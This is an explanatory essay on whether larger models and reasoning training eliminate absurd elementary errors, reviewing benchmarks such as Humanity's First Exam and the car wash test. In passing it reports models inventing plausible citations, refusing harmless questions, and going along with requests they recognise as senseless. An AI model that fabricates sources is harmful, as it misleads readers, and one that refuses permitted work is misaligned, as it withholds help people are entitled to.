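# Whether scale and reasoning training eliminate absurd AI errors

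## What counts as an absurd error, and what scale and reasoning training are

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now do work that until recently took experts, but they still sometimes get elementary things wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) showed models a picture of coffee mugs and asked how many of the mugs at the front had no steam rising from them. Models from more than one company failed to give the correct answer, which is four. GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models they tested, answered wrongly on about 3% of its tries at their 544 questions of this general kind. It scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, it has helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

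Much of the progress in AI systems has come from making them larger and from training them to write out long chains of working before they answer. More of the same could eliminate elementary errors too, or it could only make them rarer, in which case somebody may still have to review the systems' output before it takes effect. To tell which, we need to know what sort of error is at issue, what causes it, and what "eliminate" means.

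### What makes an error absurd

An absurd error is a wrong output on a task that nearly any attentive person would get right, from a system that succeeds at much harder tasks. Both conditions must hold. A phone keyboard that suggests a silly next word has not made an absurd error, because nobody relies on it for anything harder.

Kelly and colleagues chose their questions by a similar standard. The task had to be easy to explain, people had to be able to solve it with common sense or plain perception, and a leading model's failure had to look absurd given its other abilities. They call this last property "shock value". It is hard to measure reliably because people stop being shocked by errors they see often, so how often people answer the question correctly is a steadier measure.

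A set of "easy" questions measures absurd errors only as far as someone has tested it on people. Kelly and colleagues gave each original question to four people with pen and paper and no calculator, and kept it only if at least three of them solved it. On the questions they kept, people were right 90.8% of the time, and a reviewer attributed every miss to the person rather than the question. On SimpleBench, a set of trick questions meant to favour ordinary human reasoning, nine people averaged 83.7%, and its makers have since struck out their claim that this beats every model tested. Those people got about one answer in six wrong, so a model's wrong answer on a typical SimpleBench question is weak evidence of an absurd error.

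The definition excludes some related errors. A flawed proof of a research-level theorem does not count, because the task is hard and most mathematicians would fail at it too. A wrong drug dose in an otherwise sound medical summary may do far more harm than a miscounted mug. It does not count either, because most people could not have supplied the right dose and would not notice the wrong one.

Careless slips are borderline cases. Kelly and colleagues asked four people to list the capital letters in a sentence, and three of them left one out or added one. People usually correct such a mistake on a second look, which is why the definition specifies attentive people. Some machine errors look similar. In 42 of 132 failures at simple text procedures, most of them by the smallest models, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote down a different one. These errors are hard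 to excuse as slips, because a program doesn't get tired or bored. But models mostly fail in different places from people. Across the candidate questions, people did best on the visual ones, where models did worst.

In a photograph of keys bunched on a ring, some keys may be half hidden behind others. Such cases are common, since partly hidden, overlapping or drawn-over objects played a part in 16% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues classified. If enough of every key is visible that careful people agree there are seven, then "six" is an absurd error, even though it is close. If one key is completely hidden behind another, or careful people split between seven and eight, then there is no answer that nearly everyone reaches, so the miscount is not absurd.

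An error can be absurd even when the task takes a person more than a glance. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents 85 picture puzzles, such as following a rope through its crossings or counting separate patches of grassland from the air, that take a person some seconds of looking back and forth. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best model tested and a predecessor of GPT-6, scored 10.6%, and most of its failures count as absurd.

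An invented citation is harder to classify, but it is best treated as an absurd error wherever the model could have searched or declined to answer. OpenAI, presenting case studies of scientists who worked with GPT-5, warned that the model can sometimes make up plausible citations. (This is one form of hallucination, a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.) The definition of an absurd error depends on how easy the task was, and here the task was to name a work that exists. Someone who can't think of one can look it up or admit defeat, and few attentive people would make one up instead. This shouldn't be overstated, since three out of four people named a real treaty when Kelly and colleagues asked about a historical event that never happened. Citing a real paper that doesn't quite support the claim is an ordinary error. An invented citation has a likely title and likely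 names, so it looks as plausible as the wrong drug dose. Unlike the miscounted mugs, it can't be caught at a glance, which matters a good deal to anyone whose job is to check.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Ordinary software then picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the function again, until the answer is complete.

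One well-known error, miscounting letters, comes from tokens. The word "strawberry" reaches the model as a few chunks rather than ten letters, so the model can count the R's only if it has indirectly learned how those chunks are spelled. Most 2024 models got letter counts wrong about half the time, according to Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, and in June 2026 Google's AI Overview was still counting P's in the word "Google".

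The model usually picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities, which engineers call sampling. Suppose a model is about to give the number of mugs in a picture, with probabilities of 90% for "4", 8% for "5" and 2% for "3". If "4" is correct, the same model looking at the same picture will give a wrong count one time in ten. Two common settings change this. Temperature, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.7, the value SimpleBench uses, the chance of "4" rises to about 96.5%. The other setting, top-p, keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen share, and discards the rest. SimpleBench sets this share at 95%, which "4" now exceeds by itself, so the model always gives the correct count.

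That works because the likeliest answer happened to be right. If the model had put 60% on "5" and 40% on "4", the same temperature would have raised the chance of a wrong answer to about 64%. Some errors come and go between tries, while a model makes others nearly every time, and a fix for one kind can make the other worse.

Both kinds occur in practice. In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) asked eight models questions such as whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an agency across the street. Claude Opus 4.6, with extended reasoning, was right on 80.3% of its tries, but it got only 74.0% of the questions right on every try. (Tang reports ten tries per question, but also 300 responses per model to 100 questions, which makes three. The percentages fit three.) On three of the questions, every model was wrong on every try.

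### Scale and reasoning training

Scale means the size of a model, the size of its training data and the amount of computing used to train it. Developers usually raise all three together. In pretraining, the first stage, they run the model over trillions of tokens of text and adjust its parameters to give the actual next token a higher probability, p. Formally, they minimise the average of −log p. This average falls quite predictably as scale grows, which is a large part of why companies have been willing to pay for greater scale. But because it is an average, a mistake on a kind of question that turns up once in ten million tokens hardly changes it.

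Reasoning training comes afterwards and produces a reasoning model. It relies largely on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores on its own attempts. The developer gives the model a problem with a checkable answer and has it write several attempts with full working, and a program scores the final answers. The developer then updates the model to make the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable. Over many rounds, the working gets longer and starts to include second methods and corrections, because attempts with those features score better.

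One common version of the method scores each attempt against the average of its group. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success scores +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight succeed, every attempt scores zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When a model gets an easy question right 99% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight will be entirely correct. Rare lapses on easy questions therefore get very little correction, while problems at the edge of the model's ability get a great deal. Developers who know where the lapses occur can collect them and train on them specially.

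This kind of training also depends on what a program can score. In the August 2026 essay *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that mathematics and coding are special because software can verify the answers and produce endless correct examples, whereas nobody can verify a military strategy that way. The essay also quotes the computer scientist Ernie Davis, who thought it "quite safe" to say that no AI system could put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into strictly logical form. Anthropic published such a proof in September, as it recounts in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. Davis's forecast was wrong, but formal proof is about as checkable as a task can be, so the error does little to weaken Marcus's argument about tasks that software can't check.

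The argument is weaker for absurd errors themselves, because many of them occur on tasks with checkable answers. Zhang and colleagues generated their puzzles with a program that fixed each correct answer in advance, and a developer could in principle produce training problems the same way. Marcus's point applies better to misreading a social situation than to miscounting mugs.

Training happens once, but a model also needs computing for each answer, which is called test-time compute. It can use this to work for longer, run a search, or make several attempts and take a vote. When there are two possible answers and the attempts are independent, a majority vote improves accuracy only if the model is right more than half the time. If it is right 90% of the time, the majority of three attempts is right 97.2% of the time. If it is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

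### Three meanings of "eliminate"

Average-case performance is how often a system succeeds on inputs drawn from ordinary use or from a test set. Worst-case performance is how well it does on its hardest inputs, including those chosen by an opponent. If e(x) is the chance of an error on input x, the average-case error is the mean of e(x) over the inputs people send, and the worst-case error is the largest e(x) over all the inputs anybody could send. For example, if a system always fails on one input in a million and all inputs are equally common, its average-case error is 0.0001% and its worst-case error is 100%.

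Good average performance can also mislead ordinary users, even when no adversary is involved. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a model can give a clear, correct answer to one prompt and a confident wrong answer to a similar one. A user who knows only the average has little idea which kind of answer they have received.

The claim that scale and reasoning training eliminate absurd errors can be split into claims of different strengths. The weakest is that absurd errors become rarer, which can be tested by giving the same easy questions to older and newer models. This comparison can mislead, because people tend to write such questions by looking for things that current models get wrong. Kelly and colleagues, for example, kept only questions that at least one of a small panel of models from the first half of 2026 had answered incorrectly. The models on that panel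 therefore look bad partly because of how the questions were selected, and part of any later improvement is an artefact of that selection.

A downward trend in absurd errors does not establish that they become negligible in ordinary use. That claim requires the actual error rate on a representative sample of what people ask, and questions chosen because they cause failures will overstate that rate. It also depends on the number of requests and how much harm each error does. At one absurd error per thousand requests, an office that sends a thousand requests has a 63% chance of at least one. That risk is negligible if the requests are for dinner recipes, but not if each answer triggers a bank transfer.

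The strongest claim is that even an opponent who is trying to provoke absurd errors cannot do so. If that were true, the errors would also be negligible in ordinary use, but their rarity there would not prove the claim. Millions of satisfied users are almost no evidence for it, because they were not looking for an input that causes an error, whereas an opponent can search for as long as it takes and then reuse the input. The evidence has to come from people who deliberately attack the system. A single reproducible failure refutes the claim, but a run of failed attacks shows only that those attackers found nothing with those methods.

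## Whether larger and newer models make fewer elementary mistakes

There is good evidence that absurd errors are becoming rarer. Some of the clearest comes from SimpleBench, a set of 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and verbal tricks. Each question has six options, so blind guessing would score about 17%, and a model's score is its average over five tries. In SimpleBench's first published results, which covered 13 models, OpenAI's o1-preview led with 41.7%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4% by late 2025. A copy of the leaderboard made by the browser company Tabbit on 8 September 2026 lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro second at 86.5%. If the copy is accurate, the best model's error rate fell from 58% to 13% in about two years.

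Both of those models scored above the human average of 83.7%, but this doesn't show that they have overtaken people. That average comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each, so sampling error alone could move it by about five points either way. Roughly one person answered each of the 213 questions, so nobody knows which ones nearly everyone gets right. The 13% that Fable 5.1 still misses could be mostly absurd errors, or mostly questions that people often get wrong too.

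BrainBench, Tang's set of 100 brainteasers, also shows a large gain between generations. The questions fall into 20 categories of five, each built around one kind of trap. In one category, the model has to avoid recommending a broken device, as when someone whose internet connection is down asks whether to google the problem or phone the provider. GPT-4o was right on 39.7% of its tries and the much newer GPT-5.4 on 70.7%. The share of questions answered correctly on every try rose from 27% to 63%, so the newer model was also more consistent.

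Among the Claude models, the differences were smaller. Haiku 4.5, the smallest, was right on 74.3% of tries, against 77.3% for Opus 4.6, but it got only 58% of the questions right every time, against 71% for Opus. Extended reasoning added about three points for each of the two models Tang tested with and without it, but with only 100 questions, that could easily be luck. Tang also had no human baseline, so many people may make some of the same mistakes.

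### Size and reasoning training compared separately

OpenAI could have changed the model's size, data and training between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, so comparing the two shows an improvement but not which change caused it. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) includes some better-matched pairs, although this comparison was not its purpose.

Vendrow and colleagues were concerned that once models score 90% to 95% on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), researchers tend to assume that the remaining errors come from bad questions and move on to something harder. They sampled questions from 15 such benchmarks, ranging from one-step arithmetic to reading comprehension, and gave every question to several models. They then inspected by hand each question that at least one model had missed, correcting wrong answer keys and removing questions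 that were ambiguous or contradicted themselves.

The assumption that most errors come from faulty questions was right for some tests and badly wrong for others. Faulty questions accounted for 77% of the models' errors on SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems, but 5% on high-school mathematics and 10% on the Winograd questions, which ask what a pronoun refers to. In one valid Winograd question, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee.

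With the bad questions removed, Vendrow and colleagues could compare error rates properly. Meta's Llama 3.1 had an average error rate of 4.02% with 70 billion parameters and 1.91% with 405 billion. This is about as close as published evidence gets to changing size alone. The best comparison for reasoning training is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, because DeepSeek made R1 by giving reasoning training to the base model behind V3. The error rate was 2.85% for V3 and 1.64% for R1. Most of the gain came from a few areas: errors in counting objects fell from ten to none, and errors in high-school mathematics fell from twelve to two. Errors on DROP, a reading test, rose from three to six, which is too few to prove harm but does not suggest general improvement.

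OpenAI's o1, set to reason at length, made no errors on ten of the 15 cleaned sets. That is impressive, but the sets are small. A model that fails one question in a hundred would still answer all 273 of SVAMP's cleaned questions correctly about 6% of the time.

These results are better than earlier work would have led one to expect. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in Nature in 2024, Zhou and colleagues compared successive models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and questions about geography and science. They graded the items by how difficult people would find them. Larger models, and models with more training in following instructions, gained mostly on the hard items. They went on failing some easy ones, and Zhou and colleagues found no level of difficulty low enough for a user to rely on the answers.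 (The newer models also declined to answer less often, which matters for hallucination.)

None of the models behind this finding had reasoning training, but people still cite it as though it described current systems. By January 2025 the simplest arithmetic looked close to a safe region. Of the 24 models that Vendrow and colleagues tested, 22 made no mistakes on 100 word problems that each need a single equation. But all 24 got at least three of the Winograd questions wrong, so a model's reliability on simple arithmetic was no reason to trust it to work out what a pronoun refers to.

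### The car wash question

In February 2026 a single question did a lot to spread the impression that larger and newer models do not make fewer elementary mistakes. A Mastodon user called Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. All four said to walk, according to Jo's *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), even though the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

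Four days after the post, Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reported the results of asking each model the question ten times. Five models gave the correct answer, "drive", every time, and 33 never did. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were wrong every time. The small and fairly old Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right all ten times. Perplexity's Sonar had earlier passed a single trial, but on the grounds that driving is greener because walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the ten repeats it gave the same reasoning but answered "walk".

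Wunderlich also had the question put to 10,000 people, and 71.5% correctly said drive. Some of the rest surely weren't paying attention. But someone who picks one of two answers at random is right half the time, so random clicking would explain all the wrong answers only if 57% of the people did it. Some people probably do fall for the question, which makes it a borderline case of an absurd error, despite its fame.

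A correct answer to the car wash question is also weak evidence of understanding. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined seven models whose internal probabilities anyone can read, and varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Distance should make no difference to a model that understands the question, because the car has to get there however far it is. For comparison, they asked about going to a coffee shop, where distance is a good reason to choose between walking and driving.

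In all seven models, the preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way for both errands. The car wash only shifted the whole curve somewhat towards driving. Six of the seven recommended walking at 100 metres, and among those six the preference did not weaken steadily with model size. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving, but mainly because it had little preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. In Wunderlich's trials, which let models write out their reasons, it recommended driving one time in ten.

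### Patching or general improvement

The patching objection is that progress on well-known questions may be a series of separate fixes. When a failure becomes famous, people post the question with the right answer, and the posts enter the training data of later models. A developer who finds the failure embarrassing can also train on it directly. The next model then gets the question right, perhaps without being any better at similar ones. The blogger chorrocks, in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, compares this to image generators, which learned to draw hands with five fingers without getting better at showing events in the right order.

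Patching a question that millions of people ask spares them a wrong answer. But few people need to be told how to get to a car wash 50 metres away, and too many other errands have an unstated requirement to patch them one by one.

The way researchers choose questions can also make progress look larger. Suppose an older and a newer model each fail 10% of questions, and their failures are unrelated. A researcher tries a large pool of questions on the older model and keeps the ones it gets wrong. If the older model fails those questions again, it scores 0% on the finished test and the newer one scores 90%, even though they are equally good. Real models share many of their failures, so the effect is usually smaller. It probably accounts for some of the rise in scores on BrainBench, because Tang chose the categories by studying failures others had already reported, including those on the car wash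 test.

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) took this kind of selection much further. Their test, SaliTrap, has 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out as stated, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. They padded the requests with numbers that could lead a model to start calculating. They tried each request on a strong reasoning model, kept the versions it failed, and rewrote the others to make the trap harder to spot. Even the best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap only 54.8% of the time. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this figure does not estimate how often such failures happen in everyday use.

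SaliTrap is still useful for comparing models because its items were new, so no model could have learned the answers from online discussion of them. Opus 4.7 scored 54.8%, compared with 44.5% for Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.5 scored 45.5%, compared with 41.2% for GPT-5.4. Patches for particular famous questions can't easily explain gains like these. But newer models don't always do better. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 14.4%, while the older R1 scored 23.8%.

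However, a model that has learned to say "drive" whenever someone mentions a car wash will also do well on many new car wash questions. To detect such crude habits, Li and colleagues wrote their questions in pairs. In one version an unstated requirement applies, and in the other a small edit removes it and reverses the sensible answer. For example, someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card can walk. They kept 100 pairs on which at least four of five human raters agreed about each version, and finalized the wording of every pair before showing it to any model.

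Their measure, selectivity, is S = p(A) − p(R), where p(A) is how often the model chooses the more demanding option (such as driving) when the requirement applies, and p(R) is how often it chooses that option after the edit removes the requirement. A perfect model has S = 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always says "drive" has S = 1 − 1 = 0, although it would answer every ordinary car wash question correctly. The table gives results from July 2026 for four of the ten models. Its last column covers only the 16 pairs that work like the car wash, where some object has to be at the destination.

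| Li and colleagues' pairs | Demanding option chosen when needed | Demanding option chosen when not needed | Selectivity | Right when an object must be there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 | 28% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 | – |

This is the best reply to the patching objection. Selectivity was well above zero for all ten models on unpublished scenarios, whereas it would have been near zero if they had only memorised some answers or learned to choose the cautious option. V4 Pro did about as well as the raters, although the raters' figure is somewhat flattering because the same ratings decided which pairs to keep. Tang's results are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Translating BrainBench into Chinese lowered average accuracy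 only from 66.6% to 64.0%, and accuracy should have fallen further if the models had memorised the English wording.

Still, when the demanding option was unnecessary, every model chose it more often than the raters did. Training on publicised failures could cause this, as could a general bias towards caution. Driving across the street for a gift card is a fairly harmless mistake. The habit matters more for measurement, because it will look like good sense on a test where the requirement applies to every question.

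Li and colleagues showed that such a test can miss the problem. They told DeepSeek-R1 to imagine, before answering, that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. Its accuracy hardly changed on questions where the requirement applied. But where the requirement did not apply, it became 31 percentage points more likely to choose the demanding option, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53. Training a model to fix these errors could have the same effect, and only the edited versions of the questions would reveal it.

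The original kind of failure also persists. Five months after the car wash question spread, GPT-5.4 answered correctly less than half the time when an object had to be at the destination. Li and colleagues also asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on one's car, and the ten models gave the correct answer, "drive", an average of 46% of the time. If developers had patched the car wash question, the fix did not carry over very far to similar questions.

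Results also depend heavily on the form of the test. V4 Pro came first of ten on the pairs and tenth of twelve on SaliTrap, while GPT-5.4 came ninth on the pairs and fourth on SaliTrap. The pairs offer two sensible-looking options, whereas SaliTrap requires the model to tell a user that the request makes no sense. Some models identify the problem and go along with the request anyway, as GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, did on 44% of the items. A model that chooses sensibly between options evidently won't always object to a senseless request, and a better score on one of these tests is a poor predictor of the score on the other.

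The 100 pairs can't yet show a trend across older and newer models. The oldest model that Li and colleagues tested on them, DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025, came second. The evidence that newer models do better therefore comes mostly from tests with weaker safeguards against patching and selection, such as SimpleBench and BrainBench. Running GPT-4o and other 2024 models on the same pairs would be a cheap way to find out how much of that improvement is general.

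## Single-try accuracy and reliability on easy tasks

A score based on one try per question doesn't distinguish absurd errors that recur every time from those that occur only on some tries. If a model always fails the same questions, users can learn to avoid them. If its errors are intermittent, any question could produce one, and a model that reads an invoice correctly on Monday may misread it on Tuesday. Researchers have to ask each question several times to find out which kind of error a model makes.

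### Measures of repeated success

Most published scores are pass@1, the chance that a single try is correct. For tasks such as writing code, researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries is correct, because a program can test all the attempts and keep one that works. Failed attempts can't be discarded this way when they have real effects, such as sending a customer a refund. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of AI systems that handle customer service, therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all k tries are correct.

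If a model answers a question n times and gets c answers right, the estimates are:

- pass@1 = c/n
- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and it is zero when k is larger than n. If a model gets five of six answers right, its pass@1 is 5/6, or 83%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six answers, and five of them contain only right answers, so its pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. All 15 contain at least one right answer, so its pass@4 is 100%.

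According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), the estimated margin of error is zero when every observed try succeeds, even though the true success rate may be below 100%.

Kelly and colleagues extended these measures to families of four questions that test the same skill with different surface details. If j runs over the four questions in a family, then:

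- family pass@k = 1 − the product over j of (1 − pass@k of question j)
- family pass^k = the product over j of pass^k of question j

With k = 4, family pass^4 is the estimated chance that all 16 tries, four at each question, are correct. The estimate is based on the six answers each model gave to each question. The measure is severe, since one wrong answer among a family's 24 cuts its score to 33%, and three wrong answers to the same question cut it to zero.

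Small failure rates compound across questions. Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's flagship model, averages a pass^4 of 93.8% on single questions. If its failures on the four questions in a family were independent, it would pass the whole family 0.938⁴ = 77.4% of the time. The measured rate is a little higher, at 80.5%, because the failures cluster slightly in the same families, which leaves more families with no failures.

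The same arithmetic gives a figure that is far too low if it starts from single tries. Carbon's pass@1 is 95.6%, and 0.956¹⁶ is only 49%. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) gives this kind of formula for independent tries at one task, and adds that real runs often deviate from it. They deviate here mainly because Carbon gets most questions right every time and a few wrong nearly every time, so its errors spoil far fewer families than evenly spread errors would. Reliability therefore can't be calculated from a single-try score, even a precise one.

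### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues at Google started from elementary AI mistakes that people posted on X and Reddit. They sorted a pilot set of 500 questions into 23 skills, such as counting objects, reordering a string of letters or obeying an instruction not to do something. They then wrote new questions for each skill and kept the 321 that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries.

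For each of these they wrote four variants, changing the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of a picture. At least one model on the panel, which had by then grown to seven, also had to answer each variant incorrectly. One original question is to list the colour of the second letter in every word of a sentence. One of its variants is about the third letters of the words in a neon sign, and another is about the vowels in a phrase.

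Of the 315 complete families, Kelly and colleagues dropped 64 because too few people solved the original question. They dropped another 115, nearly half of those left, after an audit for ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and variants that changed the task. They then removed one variant from each surviving family, which left 136 families and 544 questions. Of those questions, 316 include a picture.

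They gave the questions to 18 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, without search or other tools. The table shows eight of the models at their highest tested reasoning settings.

| Model | One try correct | At least one of four correct | All four correct | All 16 in a family correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
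| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five most reliable models score almost the same on a single try, at 96% to 98%, but range from 80.5% to 92.4% when all 16 tries must succeed. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points over a whole family.

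Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. The other half comes from questions it sometimes got right. The split matters because retrying or taking a vote can only help with inconsistent errors. (Error-incoherence, the inconsistent share of a model's error, is a formal measure of the same thing.)

GPT-6.2 Astra has hardly any inconsistent errors left. It has a 97.9% chance of getting a question right at least once in four tries and a 97.5% chance of getting it right all four times. It nearly always fails on about 11 of the 544 questions and nearly always succeeds on the rest, so running it again would improve its results very little.

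This counts against Kelly and colleagues' conclusion that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of capability, which they base on the models solving nearly every family at least once. Family pass@4 is very easy to pass, since one success in 16 tries across four questions is enough. A model could fail three of the four questions every time and still score 100%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which is wrong on almost a third of its tries, scores 98.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra may well have the general skill that each family tests, but it apparently can't apply that skill to those 11 or so questions.

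### Larger and newer models

Larger models mostly did better on the exam. The smallest models from Google and OpenAI, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-6 Luna, passed whole families only 18.6% and 25.6% of the time. The two exceptions are Google's middle-tier Neon, which beat the flagship Carbon, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which beat the larger Opus 5.5 by 67.6% to 63.0%. Neither gap is large compared with the margins of error, which are about five to eight points for these models. Refusals also explain much of the gap between the Claude models. Opus 5.5 refused to answer harmless questions on 1.6% of its tries, which lowered its score by 4.4 points.

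Newer versions are much more reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol got whole families right 54.2% of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol 79.1% and GPT-6.2 Sol 86.9%. Claude Fable rose from 49.7% to 73.7% between versions 5.1 and 5.2. None of these models was on the panels that Kelly and colleagues used to choose questions, so the selection problem that distorts many comparisons between old and new models is milder here. Some of it remains because GPT-5.5 was on the panels and GPT-5.6 probably shares some of its weaknesses. Still, this is some of the best evidence that the reliability floor (how often a model gets an easy task right every time, in every variant) is rising quickly.

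### What longer reasoning fixes

Kelly and colleagues also ran models at different reasoning settings. Gemini 4 Carbon wrote an average of 29 tokens of working per question at its low setting and 6,616 at its high setting. Its family pass^4 rose from 63.1% at the low setting to 80.5% at the high setting.

Nearly all of that gain came from questions that don't require vision. Carbon rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. Across all 18 models, higher settings added an average of 28.5 points on tasks with restrictive instructions and 1.9 points on counting objects in pictures. This is probably because a model can write down and check each step when sorting a list, but if it misreads a picture, the rest of its reasoning builds on that mistake.

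A little reasoning often improves scores substantially. Gemini 3.6 Flash passed 8.0% of families with no reasoning, 36.6% at its low setting and 44.7% at its high one. Some models gained nothing from the higher setting. Gemini 4 Neon scored 86.8% at low and 85.8% at its highest, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen's score on vision tasks fell from 62.1% to 47.9%. That drop could be partly chance, since there were only 51 vision families.

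These comparisons use the same model at each setting, so they isolate the effect of test-time compute. They can't show how much reasoning training contributes to a model's reliability. They suggest that longer answers will remove many absurd errors in text but very few in pictures.

### Which questions defeat models

Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). Claude Fable 5.2 assigned these causes by reading one failed answer for each question and model. Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the classification and put the visual share at 72%. Both judges were among the models tested, so the figures are approximate. Pictures appear in 58% of the questions, and a test with fewer pictures would have produced a smaller visual share.

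In another 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the changed detail, or accepted a false premise. Of 303 counting errors, 173 were near misses, such as a count that was off by one. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases they failed, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. These figures don't show whether doubt is a useful sign of an error, because nobody counted how often the models hedged when they were right.

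A model that fails a question usually answers its variants correctly. Among the 12 most reliable models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions. But different companies' models tend to fail the same one. In families where at least three models failed, the question with the most failures accounted for 61% of them on average, compared with 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random question. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 failures in 108 tries. The other three questions had 11 failures in total.

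Something about particular pictures and wordings causes models trained separately by different companies to fail. Neither a missing skill nor random noise explains this pattern well. The question may have a hidden flaw, although this family had passed the audit. Whatever the cause, a second model is a weaker check on the first than its accuracy suggests. If two models are each wrong 3% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong 0.09% of the time. If they fail on the same questions, both could be wrong as much as 3% of the time.

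People and models also do worse on different kinds of tasks. On the 315 candidate questions, people were right 84% of the time on vision and 76% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks. On the final questions, the models averaged 83% on vision and 98% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks. Kelly and colleagues ranked 19 skills by human accuracy and by model accuracy and found a rank correlation of −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders and 0 would mean no relation. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right.

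The way the questions were created probably exaggerates this reversal. To make a 2026 model fail at logic, a question writer may need something long or fiddly that will make people fail too, whereas a simple picture of some mugs is enough to make the model miscount. But this doesn't explain why, among the final original questions, models were right 89% of the time on those that all four people had solved and 93% on those that one person had missed. How easy a question seems to a person is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will get it right, and the difference between human and machine errors affects how much a human reviewer can add.

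### How people would do on the same test

Nobody knows how a person would score on the exam's main measure, because people tried each original question only once and never tried the variants. Their accuracy was 90.8%, lower than the pass@1 of 12 of the 18 models. If people's errors were independent from try to try, their chance of making no errors would be 68% over four questions and 21% over 16 tries. People would probably do better than 21%, since some are more careful than others and some questions trip up more people. But GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% could easily be higher than the human score on this measure.

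The exam is therefore good evidence that models still fail at particular tasks that careful people find easy, but it does little to show that models are less dependable than people at easy tasks in general. All four people solved 86 of the original questions. On the families for those questions, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it every time ranges from 7.0 to 80.6 points across the models, similar to the range of 7.6 to 80.1 points on the full set.

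The failure rates also don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because each question had already been answered incorrectly by at least one model. This selection affects the newest models less directly, as 16 of the 18 came out after Kelly and colleagues had finished collecting questions.

Most of the questions with pictures use images generated by Gemini, which can contain odd details that a photograph would not. These oddities were probably not the main problem, because people did better on the vision questions than on any other kind. Google's models had no obvious advantage on Gemini's images, since GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on them. Results may still differ on ordinary photographs.

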